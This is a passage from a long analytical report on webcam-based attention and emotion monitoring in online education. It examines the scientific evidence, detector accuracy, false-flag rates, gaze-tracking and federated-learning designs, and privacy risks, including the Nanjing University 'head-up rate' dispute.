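| Answering questions | American | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Answering questions | Turkish | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Following instruction | American | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Following instruction | Turkish | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The researchers got clearly better results without the video when pupils were answering questions. The case for a camera is stronger in a live lecture, where students may do nothing that a platform can record.

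Even perfect agreement among experts would only show that they interpret faces in the same way. Ten observers could agree that a student gazing out of the window is bored when she is actually working out a proof. Aslan told Protocol that Intel had not assessed whether its models matched students' actual emotions, but had asked how far a teacher could trust the models. It's hard to see why a teacher should trust them without knowing whether they match what students feel.

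### The scientific dispute over faces and feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the main scientific review, examined whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. An emotion detector that relies on faces needs all three to be true.

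Facial expressions are linked to emotions, but only weakly. In an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected expression in only 22% of emotional episodes on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett explains that people scowl about a quarter of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating. Software that treats a scowl as a bad sign could therefore flag students who are concentrating.

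Barrett and colleagues also found that people agree much more about a face when they choose from a short list of emotions than when they use their own words. A short list rules out other interpretations, and people will call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" if the task suggests it. The experts in Intel's study chose from three labels, so some of their agreement may have come from the list.

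The review concludes that existing technology detects facial movements, not emotions, and that attempts to read feelings from faces alone are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Intel could fairly reply that it did not use faces alone. The review also concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, not boredom or confusion. Its authors think their conclusions extend to other emotions studied with similar methods. Even if they don't, a lack of evidence about boredom does not support a company's attempt to detect it.

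Other psychologists think this is too pessimistic. In a companion article, also summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner argued that expressions carry meaning even if they don't match six emotions one to one. They wanted researchers to measure the voice, head and body as well as the face.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 for how often emotions occurred with the full predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that their data showed a substantial association, as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both sides could be right about the size, since an effect can be large for social psychology and still be a poor guide to one person. In the analysis of 76 studies,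 the average correlation between the strength of the expression and the emotion was 0.31, so one accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other, which is enough to matter for a theory of emotion but not enough to tell a teacher how one student feels.

Newer research offers some support to both sides. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports especially similar meanings across cultures for 21 of 28 kinds of expression, including boredom, confusion, concentration and interest. This weakens the claim that boredom looks different everywhere, but the study concerns what people think a face means, and people can agree on a wrong reading. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* addresses more directly whether expressions reflect what people feel. Its analysis of 45,231 videos of people's reactions identified 12 dimensions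 of expression that distinguished their emotional experiences. By contrast, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even actors, given detailed scenarios, portrayed only 3 of 13 emotions with moderate consistency.

There is less evidence about disabled students. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues compared methods for detecting mind wandering, they left neurodivergent participants, such as people with ADHD, out of two eye-tracking datasets to keep the results comparable. That was reasonable for a comparison, but the accuracy figures from those datasets don't show how well the methods work for these students. One study in their review found that personalised models were more accurate for a range of learners, including neurodivergent ones. A school that wanted to use these models would have to collect more data about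 each student, possibly including a diagnosis.

### How accurate engagement inference is now

The methods have improved since 2022. Vedernikov (2026), in *PriorNet*, tested a new model on four collections of face videos and beat the earlier results he considered comparable on each. The model takes 16 frames from a clip, finds the face in each and estimates engagement from the sequence. The labels come from observers in two of the datasets and from the participants themselves in the other two:

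| Dataset | People | Who judged engagement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngageNet | 127 | Three experts per clip | 73.6% accuracy on four levels |
| DAiSEE | 112 | Outside observers | 69.1% accuracy on four levels |
| DREAMS | 32 | Participants, every 40 seconds | Weighted F1 of 0.515 |
| PAFE | 15 | Participants, every 40 seconds | Weighted F1 of 0.780 |

The model was tested on people whose videos it had not trained on, which is the right test for a product that will be used on new students. Still, on both of the larger datasets it puts more than a quarter of clips in the wrong category, as judged by an observer. The EngageNet result also comes from only 11 people, in a public validation set that developers can use to tune their models.

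PAFE looks better because its participants reported their own attention, but weighted F1 gives more weight to the more common answer. If a fifth of the answers reported inattention, roughly the share Bodonhelyi and colleagues report for Korean webcam recordings of lectures, a program that always answered "focused" would score about 0.71. The new model's 0.78 is only slightly better.

Some of the progress creates new problems for students. The biggest improvement in Vedernikov's model came from how it handles frames in which the software can't find a face. Earlier systems often discarded these frames, while his replaces them with black images and lets the model learn what they mean. He doesn't assume that a missing face means a disengaged student, but a model could easily learn to treat it that way, and the software may lose sight of a student's face when they bend over a notebook. *ViBED-Net*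 (Gothwal, Banaerjee and Biswas, 2025) improved accuracy on DAiSEE by analysing the whole picture as well as the face, which for a student at home may include their bedroom.

Detection is often less accurate for people who weren't in the training data. Bodonhelyi and colleagues give an example from brain recordings. When earlier researchers used the same people in training and testing, their program ranked a wandering moment above an attentive one 88% of the time. With new people, the best method did so 59% of the time. Webcam systems carry the same risk because a program can learn the habits of particular faces. Accuracy can also be poor when the task changes. Models that other researchers had trained on laboratory videos of people reading reached an F1 of only 0.25 to 0.35 on the Korean lecture recordings.

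General-purpose AI models have not solved this problem. *Context Matters* (2026) describes a system for physical classrooms that first lists a student's actions and then has a language model judge whether the student is engaged. The researchers tested it on a different class with eight new students. When people listed the actions, 81% of the "disengaged" labels were correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, listed them from the video, only 56% were correct, and the system labelled 28 of the 73 engaged segments as disengaged. The language model could judge engagement fairly well, but it depended on a good description of the student's actions. Newer models may describe those actions more accurately, but that would not establish what a student is thinking.

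Some reported accuracy figures are much higher. *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) reports 93.3% for a system that combines images, sound and text. A school that sees such a figure should ask who supplied the correct answers, whether the system was tested on students it had not been trained on, and how common each answer was.

### How many flags would be false

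Even a very good detector can produce a large share of false flags when few students are inattentive. Suppose that 3 of the 30 students in an online class are inattentive at a given moment, and that a detector is right 90% of the time about attentive and inattentive students alike. On average, it will flag 2.7 of the 3 inattentive students (3 × 0.9) and 2.7 of the 27 attentive ones (27 × 0.1), so half of its flags will be false.

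The result depends on the assumptions. If the detector is looking for mind wandering, 9 inattentive students out of 30 may be more realistic. A 90% detector is much less realistic. The best method on the Korean recordings, which caught 53.5% of wandering moments, also flagged about 33% of attentive ones, as its other results imply. The table applies both detectors to the same class:

| Inattentive students out of 30 | Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
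|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% accurate | 2.7 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% accurate | 8.1 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 3 | Best on Korean recordings | 1.6 | 8.9 | 85% |
| 9 | Best on Korean recordings | 4.8 | 6.9 | 59% |

False flags also add up over a lesson. If the 90% detector checks once a minute for 50 minutes, a student who pays attention throughout will get five false flags on average. Some students will probably get more than others, because a student who scowls in concentration or looks down to write will trigger the same mistake repeatedly. A teacher who reviews the totals at the end of term may mistake these errors for a pattern of inattention.

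The same detector could be more useful if it showed only a class-level score. When the number of inattentive students rises from three to nine, the 90% detector goes from flagging about five students to about ten. A lecturer could notice the increase and stop to ask what was unclear, without knowing which students the software had flagged.

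## A tool that sends gaze coordinates instead of video

In *Augmenting Online Classes with an Attention Tracking Tool May Improve Student Engagement*, Sharma, Amin and Fuad (2022) describe a prototype they built to score a class as a whole. Each student's browser estimates where on the screen the student is looking and sends only those positions to a server, which combines them into one score. They left out video "to eschew ethical concerns", so nobody sees the student's bedroom. Because the score covers the whole class, the teacher does not learn who looked away. The prototype is therefore a good test of whether attention monitoring becomes acceptable when it no longer sends video.

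### The teachers' case

The researchers held a round table with 12 university teachers who had taught undergraduates online during the pandemic. The teachers said it was close to impossible to watch a whole class on a video call, especially while sharing slides. Many students were reluctant to turn on their cameras because they wanted privacy or had slow connections. Some teachers kept asking "Are you guys with me?", but the strongest students usually answered while most of the class stayed silent. All 12 teachers wanted a way to tell how engaged their students were.

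This is a better reason for monitoring than a general wish to see faces. These teachers had found that asking the class aloud, the obvious less intrusive method, reached only the confident students. But a short anonymous quiz would also reach the silent ones, as would the "muddiest point" notes that Dancey collects in Chicago.

Many of the teachers also worried that students were taking online classes less seriously, and suspected them of browsing social media. Their concern was more about supervision than feedback. The researchers also hoped to address it, by making students self-conscious enough to pay attention.

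### From the eye to the alert

The tool assumes that students who are following a lecture will look at the same part of the screen, since a lecturer usually directs the class to one part at a time. The researchers showed three students a calculus video and asked them to concentrate as hard as they could. The students' gaze gathered on an animation in the top left corner during six seconds in which the narrator discussed it.

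In a full lesson, the tool would work like this:

1. The student opens a web page that runs in the background while the lesson takes place on Zoom or a similar service. The page loads WebGazer, a free eye-tracking program from Brown University, and the student allows it to use the camera.
2. Dots appear one at a time at 20 known positions, and the student looks at each dot and clicks it three times. WebGazer uses the clicks to learn how the student's eyes look when they point at different parts of the screen. This calibration takes about 40 seconds.
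3. During the lesson, WebGazer finds the pupils in the camera picture and estimates the gaze position as two numbers, x and y. According to Brown University's *WebGazer.js*, the project's own web page, it can supply a new estimate every few milliseconds.
4. The page sends this stream of coordinates to a server.
5. The server pools the coordinates of every student present and calculates one attention score.
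6. If the score falls below a set threshold, the teacher gets an alert.

Students need no special equipment or fast connection, and the tool ran well on cheap computers with 2 GB of memory.

Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 40 people watched a recorded lecture, and those whose gaze followed the teacher more closely did better on a test afterwards. But that experiment compared each person's gaze with what the teacher was pointing at or talking about, which takes a lot of preparation for every lecture. The new tool compares students only with one another, which makes it practical for live lessons, but it can't show whether the place they are all looking at has anything to do with the lesson.

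### What the experiment compared

To find out whether webcams could detect a shared gaze, the researchers met 31 undergraduates one at a time on Zoom. Each sat wherever they normally attended class. The researchers divided the screen into nine regions and asked the student to stare at a dot in each for about 10 seconds. They then pooled the gaze points for each region and measured how tightly they clustered, using a quantity they call cohesiveness:

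cohesiveness = (1/N) × Σ [(x_c − x_i)² + (y_c − y_i)²]

Here N is the number of gaze points, (x_i, y_i) is the position of point i, and (x_c, y_c) is the centroid, or average position, of all the points. The formula gives the mean squared distance of the points from the centroid. The name is confusing because a smaller value means a tighter cluster.

In the researchers' example, the students' gaze scored 0.074, and points scattered at random over the screen scored 0.170. The researchers had rescaled every screen to 1 by 1, so the square root of each score gives a typical distance from the centre, about 0.27 for the students and 0.41 for the random points. A circle with a radius of 0.27 covers 23% of the screen, about twice the area of one of the nine regions. Since the students were all trying to stare at the same dot, most of the spread in their gaze is probably measurement error.

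The researchers then generated 5,000 pairs of random scatters to check whether the gap of 0.097 could be chance. The difference between two random scatters almost never came close to 0.097. The other regions gave similar results. WebGazer can therefore detect, at least roughly, that a group of people is staring at one spot.

The experiment included no inattentive students, so it doesn't show that the tool can distinguish them from attentive ones. It compared people who had been told to stare with computer-generated noise, and a bored student's gaze does not look like noise. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) used WebGazer to record 2,993 American adults looking at news photographs at home. About 46% of their recorded gaze fell within a central circle covering roughly a fifth of the frame, since people tend to look near the middle of almost any picture. So thirty students gazing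 idly at the middle of a slide would also form a cluster.

An attentive class can also score badly. Suppose a slide has a graph on the left and an explanation on the right, and half the class is looking at each. If each half is as tightly clustered as the students in the experiment, and the two spots are two thirds of a screen apart, the pooled figure is:

0.074 + (½ × ½ × (⅔)²) = 0.185

That is worse than random points, even though every student is studying the slide.

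Sharma and colleagues used cohesiveness only to test the idea and had not settled how to calculate the attention score itself. The most promising method they had tried was DBSCAN, a standard algorithm for finding clusters. It groups nearby points into clusters around those with at least 100 close neighbours and discards stray points as noise. For each batch of data, the researchers used the distances between neighbouring points to decide how near counted as "close".

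DBSCAN would help with the divided slide because it can find two clusters where cohesiveness shows only a wide spread. But one of those clusters could just as well be students reading a chat window. The program also made mistakes even when everyone was looking at one dot, finding three clusters for one of the nine regions and four for another.

Some of these mistakes probably come from WebGazer. Its mean squared error was below 0.1 on average, so a typical miss could be up to nearly a third of the screen. The error was slightly above 0.1 for the 11 of 31 students who wore glasses. They complained that the tracker could not follow them near the bottom of the screen. In a larger comparison, *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) put WebGazer's average error at 4.51 cm, almost a quarter of the height of a typical 15-inch laptop screen. Their own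 company's tracker, Chiasm, missed by 2.18 cm. They have an interest in that result, but they used the same procedure for both trackers, with 101 people on each. Glasses also made Chiasm less accurate.

A better tracker would make the score more precise but would not show what it means. To find that out, Sharma and colleagues planned at least ten online classes of more than 30 students, with a proctor watching each student to judge how engaged they were. That would be a much better test than random points, but the tool would learn only to agree with an observer, as Intel's models did.

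### What 31 students thought of it

After the staring task, the researchers interviewed the same 31 students about using the tool in real classes. Eighteen were reluctant to share video of themselves, but only two raised concerns about sharing their gaze. All 31 found the tool easy to use, and they liked that it put little load on their computers and internet connections.

Twelve students said they were often inclined to browse social media when a notification interrupted them or the lesson became hard or dull. Students thought the tool might show a teacher when to slow down and explain something again. That would benefit the students themselves, which counts in the tool's favour, but the researchers had not yet run it in a real class, so it is not known whether it would help in this way.

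The large gap between 18 and two is good evidence that students object less to sharing coordinates than to sharing video. It is weaker evidence that they would accept the tool in a compulsory course. All 31 had agreed to join a gaze-tracking study, which paid them 100 taka (about $1.20), and anyone who strongly disliked the idea could have stayed away. They were also answering the tool's designers, and sharing gaze coordinates sounds mild right after a question about sharing video.

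The interviewers also assured the students that nobody would have access to their video or to any individual's gaze data. The result of two objections out of 31 therefore applies to a tool that gives nobody access to either.

### Who can see what

WebGazer can avoid sending video because it analyses the pictures inside the browser. Brown University's *Software turns webcams into eye-trackers* (2016) states that the software reports only the location of the gaze to the website. The camera still runs for the whole lesson, though, and the student has to keep their face in front of it.

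The promise about individual gaze data depends on whoever runs the server, because each student's coordinates arrive there separately before anything pools them:

| Place | Information | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| Student's browser | Camera pictures and gaze coordinates | One student's |
| Server, before pooling | Stream of gaze coordinates | One student's |
| Server, after pooling | Attention score | The whole class's |
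| Teacher's screen | Alert or score | The whole class's |

Only the last two rows are anonymous. In Sirotkina's recordings, WebGazer produced about 40 estimates a second, so a 50-minute lesson would send the server about 120,000 pairs of coordinates for each student. The operator could delete them at once, keep them for years, or use the cohesiveness formula to calculate how far each student's gaze was from the rest of the class. With only a small change to the software, the operator could then give each student an attention score, and students would see no difference on their screens.

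Sharma and colleagues set no limit on how long the server may keep the streams. They pledge to publish their code and all the data they have collected. Sharing data is good scientific practice, and their volunteers had only looked at dots. But if they published recordings from real lessons, strangers could analyse how students, named or unnamed, had looked at a screen for an hour.

### What gaze data can reveal

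Gaze coordinates can reveal personal information even though nobody can recognise a face in them. Researchers have been extracting such information from eye movements for decades, and three kinds matter most to a student.

People move their eyes in slightly different ways, and software can use the differences to tell them apart. According to *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021), this can work on raw eye movements alone, without any knowledge of what the person was looking at. A school already knows who has logged in to a lesson, so identification adds little there. It matters more if the data leaves the school, because removing the names may not make the data anonymous. *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics* (2024) examines whether somebody could match the same person's eye movements on different devices,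 such as a laptop and a car, and describes the size of that risk as underexplored.

*Serious gaming and eye-tracking for the screening, monitoring, and diagnosis*, a review of research on children, describes gaze patterns common in ADHD, autism and dyslexia, and cheap eye-tracking tests that schools could use to screen for these conditions. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) cites other research linking eye movements to Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia. A student might welcome screening for dyslexia but would expect to be asked for consent first.

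People look longer at what interests them, and *EyeSpy* (2026) reports that earlier studies inferred preferences from where the eyes rest. Researchers have also estimated age, gender and race from gaze.

Most of these inferences require knowledge of what was on the screen. A lesson platform's operator has the lecturer's slides and can match them to the coordinates second by second. Where a student looks on organic chemistry slides reveals little about their tastes, though slides for a course on religion, politics or sexual health could reveal more. The operator wouldn't know what was in a private message that the student stopped to read.

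The prototype also sends less than a laboratory eye tracker records. It leaves out pupil size, which researchers use to measure interest and mental effort. Its error of 4.5 cm is far too large to follow someone's gaze along a line of text, which a reading test for dyslexia would probably require.

Sirotkina's study is the best guide to what WebGazer itself reveals, because the participants used their own cameras at home. She trained a program on some viewers and tested it on others, using mainly how long their gaze stayed in each place. Given one viewer aged 18 to 34 and one aged 55 or over, the program correctly picked the older one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 63% of the time when distinguishing low from high incomes and 58% when distinguishing Black from white viewers. It did no better than guessing at distinguishing Democrats from Republicans.

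One student's coordinates from WebGazer are therefore a weak clue to who that student is. But each participant looked at photographs for only about two minutes, while a term of lessons would produce many hours of data. Trackers are also improving. On recordings from equipment installed in a museum, a similar program ranked younger and older adults correctly 85% of the time, although the pictures and visitors also differed.

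Pooling did not hide the viewers' age group. When Sirotkina averaged the program's results over ten viewers from the same age group, the program distinguished younger from older groups 86% of the time. Teachers already know roughly how old their students are, so this would rarely matter in a lesson. But a pooled figure can protect each student and still reveal something about the group, such as how students from poorer areas respond to a course.

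The tool could reveal much less without losing much accuracy. Since it can barely distinguish one ninth of the screen from the next, the browser could send only the region's number, once every ten seconds. That would replace 120,000 pairs of coordinates per lesson with 300 single digits. It would also remove the fine timing, which was more useful to Sirotkina's program than the positions were. Other proposed protections restrict access to gaze data or add random noise to it. Leaving out the video was a large improvement in data minimisation, but the tool still collects far more than a class-level score needs.

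### One score for the whole class

Reporting only a class-level score addresses several objections that would remain if the tool just left out video. Zoom put its mark beside a student's name, whereas this tool gives the teacher nothing to hold against any one student. Because it doesn't flag individuals, false flags can't add up against a student over a term.

The score also makes it easier to let students refuse. Gaze data from 28 students should give nearly the same score as data from 30, so a school could let two students opt out without spoiling the result or telling the lecturer who they were. Sharma and colleagues' design, however, analyses the gaze of every student present.

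The protection depends on the size of the class. If all the students look at one spot except for one, who looks two thirds of a screen away, cohesiveness rises from 0.074 to 0.088 in a class of 30, under the same assumptions as in the divided-slide example. That change is too small for anyone to notice. In a tutorial of three, it rises to 0.173, about the same as for random points, and the teacher would get an alert with only three people to suspect. The researchers acknowledge that the tool doesn't work with a single student, but a teacher could also infer a good deal about each student from a score for two or three.

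Some of the interviewed students feared that a low class score would give the teacher a bad impression of the whole class and lower everyone's grades. Students who had paid attention would then be penalized too, and they could not contest the penalty because they would have no individual result to challenge. A school could prevent this by barring the use of the score in grading and deleting it after the lesson.

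### Nanjing University's "head-up rate"

Chinese universities have already used a class-level figure on a large scale, though in lecture halls and not in online lessons. This figure, the "head-up rate", is the percentage of students whose heads are raised. In November 2026 it caused a public dispute at Nanjing University, which had spent more than 31 million yuan on cameras and analysis software for 113 classrooms. *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王选辉, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site The Paper, traces the dispute to a notice that the system would record attendance in certain courses for a week. One teacher told a class that poor attendance could lower their marks or even cancel their exam results.

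A screenshot from a monitoring system then spread online. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) gives its figures: 159 students expected, 95 present and a head-up rate of 92.63%. The rate means only that 88 of the 95 had their heads up, though the decimals make it look like a precise measurement. It didn't identify anyone, but it appeared below camera pictures of the hall, where a viewer might have identified the other seven.

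On 4 November the university denied that attendance would affect marks. It said the system did not collect facial or other biometric data or recognise faces "without authorisation", and that it no longer calculated the head-up rate. It added that the screenshot came from another campus in May. Critics had pointed out that the university asked for face recognition in its tender. 全国教育辟谣平台's *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026), an article from a Chinese platform that rebuts rumours about education, replied that a technical option in a tender is not the same as a feature in use. That is fair, but students had no way to check which features were on.

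The promise about faces did not address the main complaints. Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent, and that counting raised heads made them uncomfortable even without face recognition. The university said it dropped the measure because students now learn in more varied ways in class, and did not cite privacy. In effect, it conceded that a student who is looking down may be working. A gaze score would have the same problem when students take notes on paper.

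Some critics would still accept a class-wide figure. In *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, 何涛 (2026) argues that such data could help a university assess its teaching as long as it is not used to judge individual students. But a class-wide figure can also be used to judge the teacher. *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (中国新闻周刊 [China News Weekly], 2026) describes a rule at Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, where attendance and head-up rates make up 30% of the main assessment of teaching quality. Teachers who finish among the university's bottom ten twice in a row lose their role as lead lecturer for the next term. Lecturers assessed this way have a strong reason to make students look up, whether or not it helps them learn.

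*公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感* (马小龙, 2026), a commentary in The Beijing News, reports that a magazine found in 2025 that students were being reminded to keep their heads up whatever happened, because the cameras were filming. One university has claimed that its monitoring system raised students' attention by 14%. If the system measures attention by counting raised heads, students could produce that gain just by keeping their heads up. Students in an online class could similarly raise the class's gaze score by staring at the lecturer's cursor.

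## Keeping the analysis on the student's own computer

Local processing means analysing the webcam video on the student's own device, without sending it elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues' tool works this way, but it sends gaze coordinates to a server. Other researchers have tried to keep the coordinates on the device too. If they succeed, a school could monitor attention without receiving images of students or records of where they looked.

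### Eye-movement synchrony

In 2021 Jens Madsen, Lucas Parra and colleagues at City College of New York published a way to do this for recorded lessons, in *Synchronized eye movements predict test scores in online video education*. Like Sharma and colleagues' tool, their method assumes that attentive students look at the same places at the same time, so it measures attention by how closely a student's gaze matches the group's, which is called synchrony.

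Madsen's team tested this by distracting people on purpose. As Bühler, Gerjets and colleagues explain in *On Task and in Sync* (2024), some participants only watched short instructional videos, while others also counted backwards in their heads in sevens from a random prime number. The eye movements of those who counted were less synchronized. People with higher synchrony also did better on a test about the video, on both factual and comprehension questions.

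The researchers repeated the result with ordinary webcams, first in a classroom and then with over 1,000 people at home, "without the need to transmit user data", according to City College of New York's *CCNY researchers demonstrate how to measure student attention during remote learning*.

It isn't obvious how a computer could compare a student with a group if nobody's data leaves home. Bühler and colleagues note that the webcam version used median values calculated in advance, so a system based on it could work like this:

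1. Researchers record the gaze of a first group of viewers and calculate the median position at each moment of the video.
2. The student's computer downloads this path along with the video.
3. During the lesson, webcam software estimates where the student is looking, and the computer compares that with the path.
4. The comparison produces one number for how closely the student followed the group.

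Sauter, Hirzle and colleagues (2022), in *Can Eye Movement Synchronicity Predict Test Performance With Unreliably-Sampled Data*, give the calculation behind that number:

synchrony = (w₁ × x) + (w₂ × y) + (w₃ × v)

Here x and y compare the student's horizontal and vertical gaze position with the median, and v does the same for eye speed. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each comparison counts. Madsen's team chose the weights that best predicted test results, so a school would need to check them on its own kind of lesson.

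"User data" can't mean everything about the user. To report that synchrony was associated with test scores, the researchers must have received at least a synchrony figure and a test result for each person. The webcam video and the gaze recording could stay on that person's computer. The method also needs a video that other people have already watched. A live lecture has no earlier audience, so students' computers would have to share gaze data during the lesson, which would again require a server.

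City College also promoted the method for entertainment, advertising and politics. Many viewers would object to a program that measured how closely they followed a campaign film, even if it too kept the video on their own computers and sent back only a score.

### An attempted reproduction

Sauter and colleagues tried to reproduce the webcam result using a commercial tracker built into Labvanced, a platform for online experiments. They recruited students through a survey website and asked them to watch three videos, each less than five minutes long, and answer six questions about each one. Before the videos, the students spent eight minutes calibrating the tracker by staring at a series of points while they held their heads still, shifted them and tilted them.

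Of the 89 students who started, 32 got through calibration and 27 gave complete data. The researchers dropped two of the 27 for failing an attention check. The tracker recorded gaze seven times a second on average, compared with 30 in the original webcam study. Synchrony did not predict the students' test scores.

This is only weak evidence against the original finding. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 25 people would detect it less than a third of the time. Sauter and colleagues also had to simplify the measure. They gave its three parts equal weight, and replaced eye speed with the distance between successive gaze positions because the tracker was too slow to measure speed. Madsen's team had excluded everyone whose webcam data had fewer than 15 readings a second. None of Sauter's participants had data above 13 readings a second, so that rule would have excluded them all.

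The rule does show a practical problem with local processing, though, because the student's own computer has to do the work. Sauter and colleagues suspected that some people dropped out because their computers weren't powerful enough. A school can't exclude students with slow laptops the way a study can. Webcam tracking has since become more useful. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review, cites a successful online replication of classic attention experiments but notes that spatial precision is still limited.

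### Better equipment, similar doubts

Bühler and colleagues avoided the equipment problem by using a laboratory eye tracker that took 250 readings a second. Their participants watched a recorded 60-minute Zoom lecture on statistics, which stopped 15 times for a question about what they had just been thinking. The researchers compared the gaze of 84 students in the ten seconds before each question.

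Students who said they had been following the lecture were slightly more synchronized with one another, but the measurements for attentive and inattentive moments overlapped heavily. If the measurements follow a bell curve, synchrony would correctly identify which of two moments was the attentive one only about 60% of the time, roughly what the KAIST prototype achieved with a webcam. Students who more often reported paying attention did better on the test afterwards, but students with higher synchrony did not.

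A real class would probably be harder. Bühler and colleagues compared students only with others in the same state, attentive or inattentive. Software in a lesson couldn't do that, because it wouldn't yet know who was attentive. It would have to compare each student with the whole class, and in this study students said they were following the lecture in only 36% of their answers. The "typical" gaze may then come mostly from students who aren't following. Some of them may be thinking usefully, since the researchers also counted students as inattentive if they were wondering whether they had understood the lecture.

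*Onscreen presence of instructors in video lectures affects learners’ neural synchrony* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reported more encouraging results from people who watched lectures in a brain scanner. Synchrony correlated with participants' comprehension (0.30), recall (0.37) and ability to apply what they had learned (0.44), so it accounted for between 9% and 19% of the variation in scores. The link is modest, and the participants had little else to look at.

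Synchrony also depends on how the lesson looks. In Gu and colleagues' study, viewers' eyes moved more alike with an animated instructor than with a human one, but learning did not differ significantly between the two groups. When Liu's team, whose experiments Bühler and colleagues describe, showed students where an expert would look, synchrony fell and test scores rose. A teacher might reasonably use synchrony to find the part of a video where a whole audience loses attention, but it is too weak a measure to judge one student.

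### Training a detector without collecting the video

A synchrony system needs other people's gaze data, and a program that detects mind wandering from a face needs clips of other people's faces, at least during training. Developers usually gather the clips on a server, where somebody could misuse or steal them. Federated learning trains one shared model while the clips stay on separate computers. In *Safeguarding Privacy*, Bodonhelyi and colleagues use it to detect mind wandering, disengagement and boredom, which they believe nobody had done before in education.

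In their design, training would go as follows:

1. A server creates a model, essentially a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, and sends a copy to each student's computer.
2. Two free programs on the computer turn ten-second clips of the student's face into features. OpenFace measures landmarks, gaze and head position, and EmoNet is an emotion-recognition program. The model receives 520 of the resulting numbers for each of 124 frames.
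3. The computer compares the model's guess about each clip with a label, such as the student's own report of having drifted off. It adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, going through the clips eight times.
4. The computer sends the adjusted weights to the server. The clips, features and labels stay where they are.
5. The server combines the weights from all the computers and sends out the new version, and the cycle starts again.

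The simplest way of combining them, FedAvg, is an average that gives more influence to students with more clips:

new weight = Σ (nᵢ / n) × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the value that student i's computer returns, nᵢ is the number of clips on that computer, and n is the total number of clips on all the computers. Suppose there are two computers, and one has 20 clips and returns 0.2 for a weight, while the other has 80 clips and returns 0.6. The new weight is (20/100 × 0.2) + (80/100 × 0.6) = 0.52.

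Bodonhelyi and colleagues tried six ways of combining the weights on five existing collections of video. They compared the results with a single model trained in the usual way, with all the data in one place. The figures are F1 scores from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | People | Task | Chance | Data in one place | FedAvg | Best of six federated methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 130 | Mind wandering while reading | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
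| Korea | 15 | Mind wandering in lectures at home | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Germany | 77 | Mind wandering in lectures in a laboratory | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| EngageNet | 99 | Disengagement | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| DAiSEE | 112 | Boredom | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The best federated method did better than the ordinary model on every dataset except the Korean one, though only just on DAiSEE. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the best of six attempts will often look good by luck. The researchers also trained a group of models on the pooled data and combined their predictions by vote. This group scored 0.48 on the Colorado recordings, higher than every federated method. Still, there is little sign that keeping the data apart makes the detector worse.

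The detectors were weak either way. On the Korean recordings, only 13% of FedAvg's alerts were correct. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms could distract students instead of helping them.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues simulated the students' computers on a server that held all the data. This is a sensible way to compare accuracy, but it doesn't test whether a working system would protect anyone's privacy. For the DAiSEE dataset, outside annotators had watched the clips and decided who looked bored, which they couldn't have done if the clips had stayed on the students' computers. A real system would have to interrupt students to ask whether they were bored. Bodonhelyi and colleagues suggest collecting new data either from students' own reports or from professionals who judge whether a student is disengaged, but professionals who work from video would need the video sent to them.

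### The ethical claims for federated learning

Bodonhelyi and colleagues write that federated learning offers "a foundational guarantee of user privacy" and fits the EU legal principle of data minimisation. They say their model could make the technology available to more learners because it runs on ordinary computers. They also say that the model does not explicitly recognise emotions, since it uses EmoNet's internal numbers rather than its emotion predictions, but one of the model's three tasks is to detect boredom.

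They recognise that privacy is not the only issue. They write that students should keep control over their data and their level of participation, and that there are concerns about whether students can opt in or out without pressure. Federated learning does not address those concerns, because the software would run the same way whether students had chosen it or their university had required it for the course.

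### What a model update can give away

Keeping the analysis on the student's computer does not guarantee even the privacy of the video. Bodonhelyi and colleagues themselves warn of attacks on the server or on students' computers. The model weights that a computer sends back depend on the student's clips, so someone who sees the weights can sometimes infer something about the clips.

A very simple model shows how. Suppose it gives each clip a score by multiplying the features x by weights w and adding a constant b, and suppose the computer trains it once on a single clip. Standard training changes both in proportion to the error e and a step size r:

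change in w = −r × e × x

change in b = −r × e

Dividing the first change by the second gives x. The server has both the weights it sent and the weights it got back, so it can recover the student's facial features exactly without receiving the clip.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues' model is much larger and trains on many clips, which mixes their effects and makes it far harder to recover the data from an update. An attacker would also first recover measurements of a face, not a picture. But the update could reveal simpler facts. In the Colorado data, 15 people never reported mind wandering, and eight supplied only examples of it. Training on only one answer pushes a model towards that answer, so someone comparing individual updates could probably pick out some of these people.

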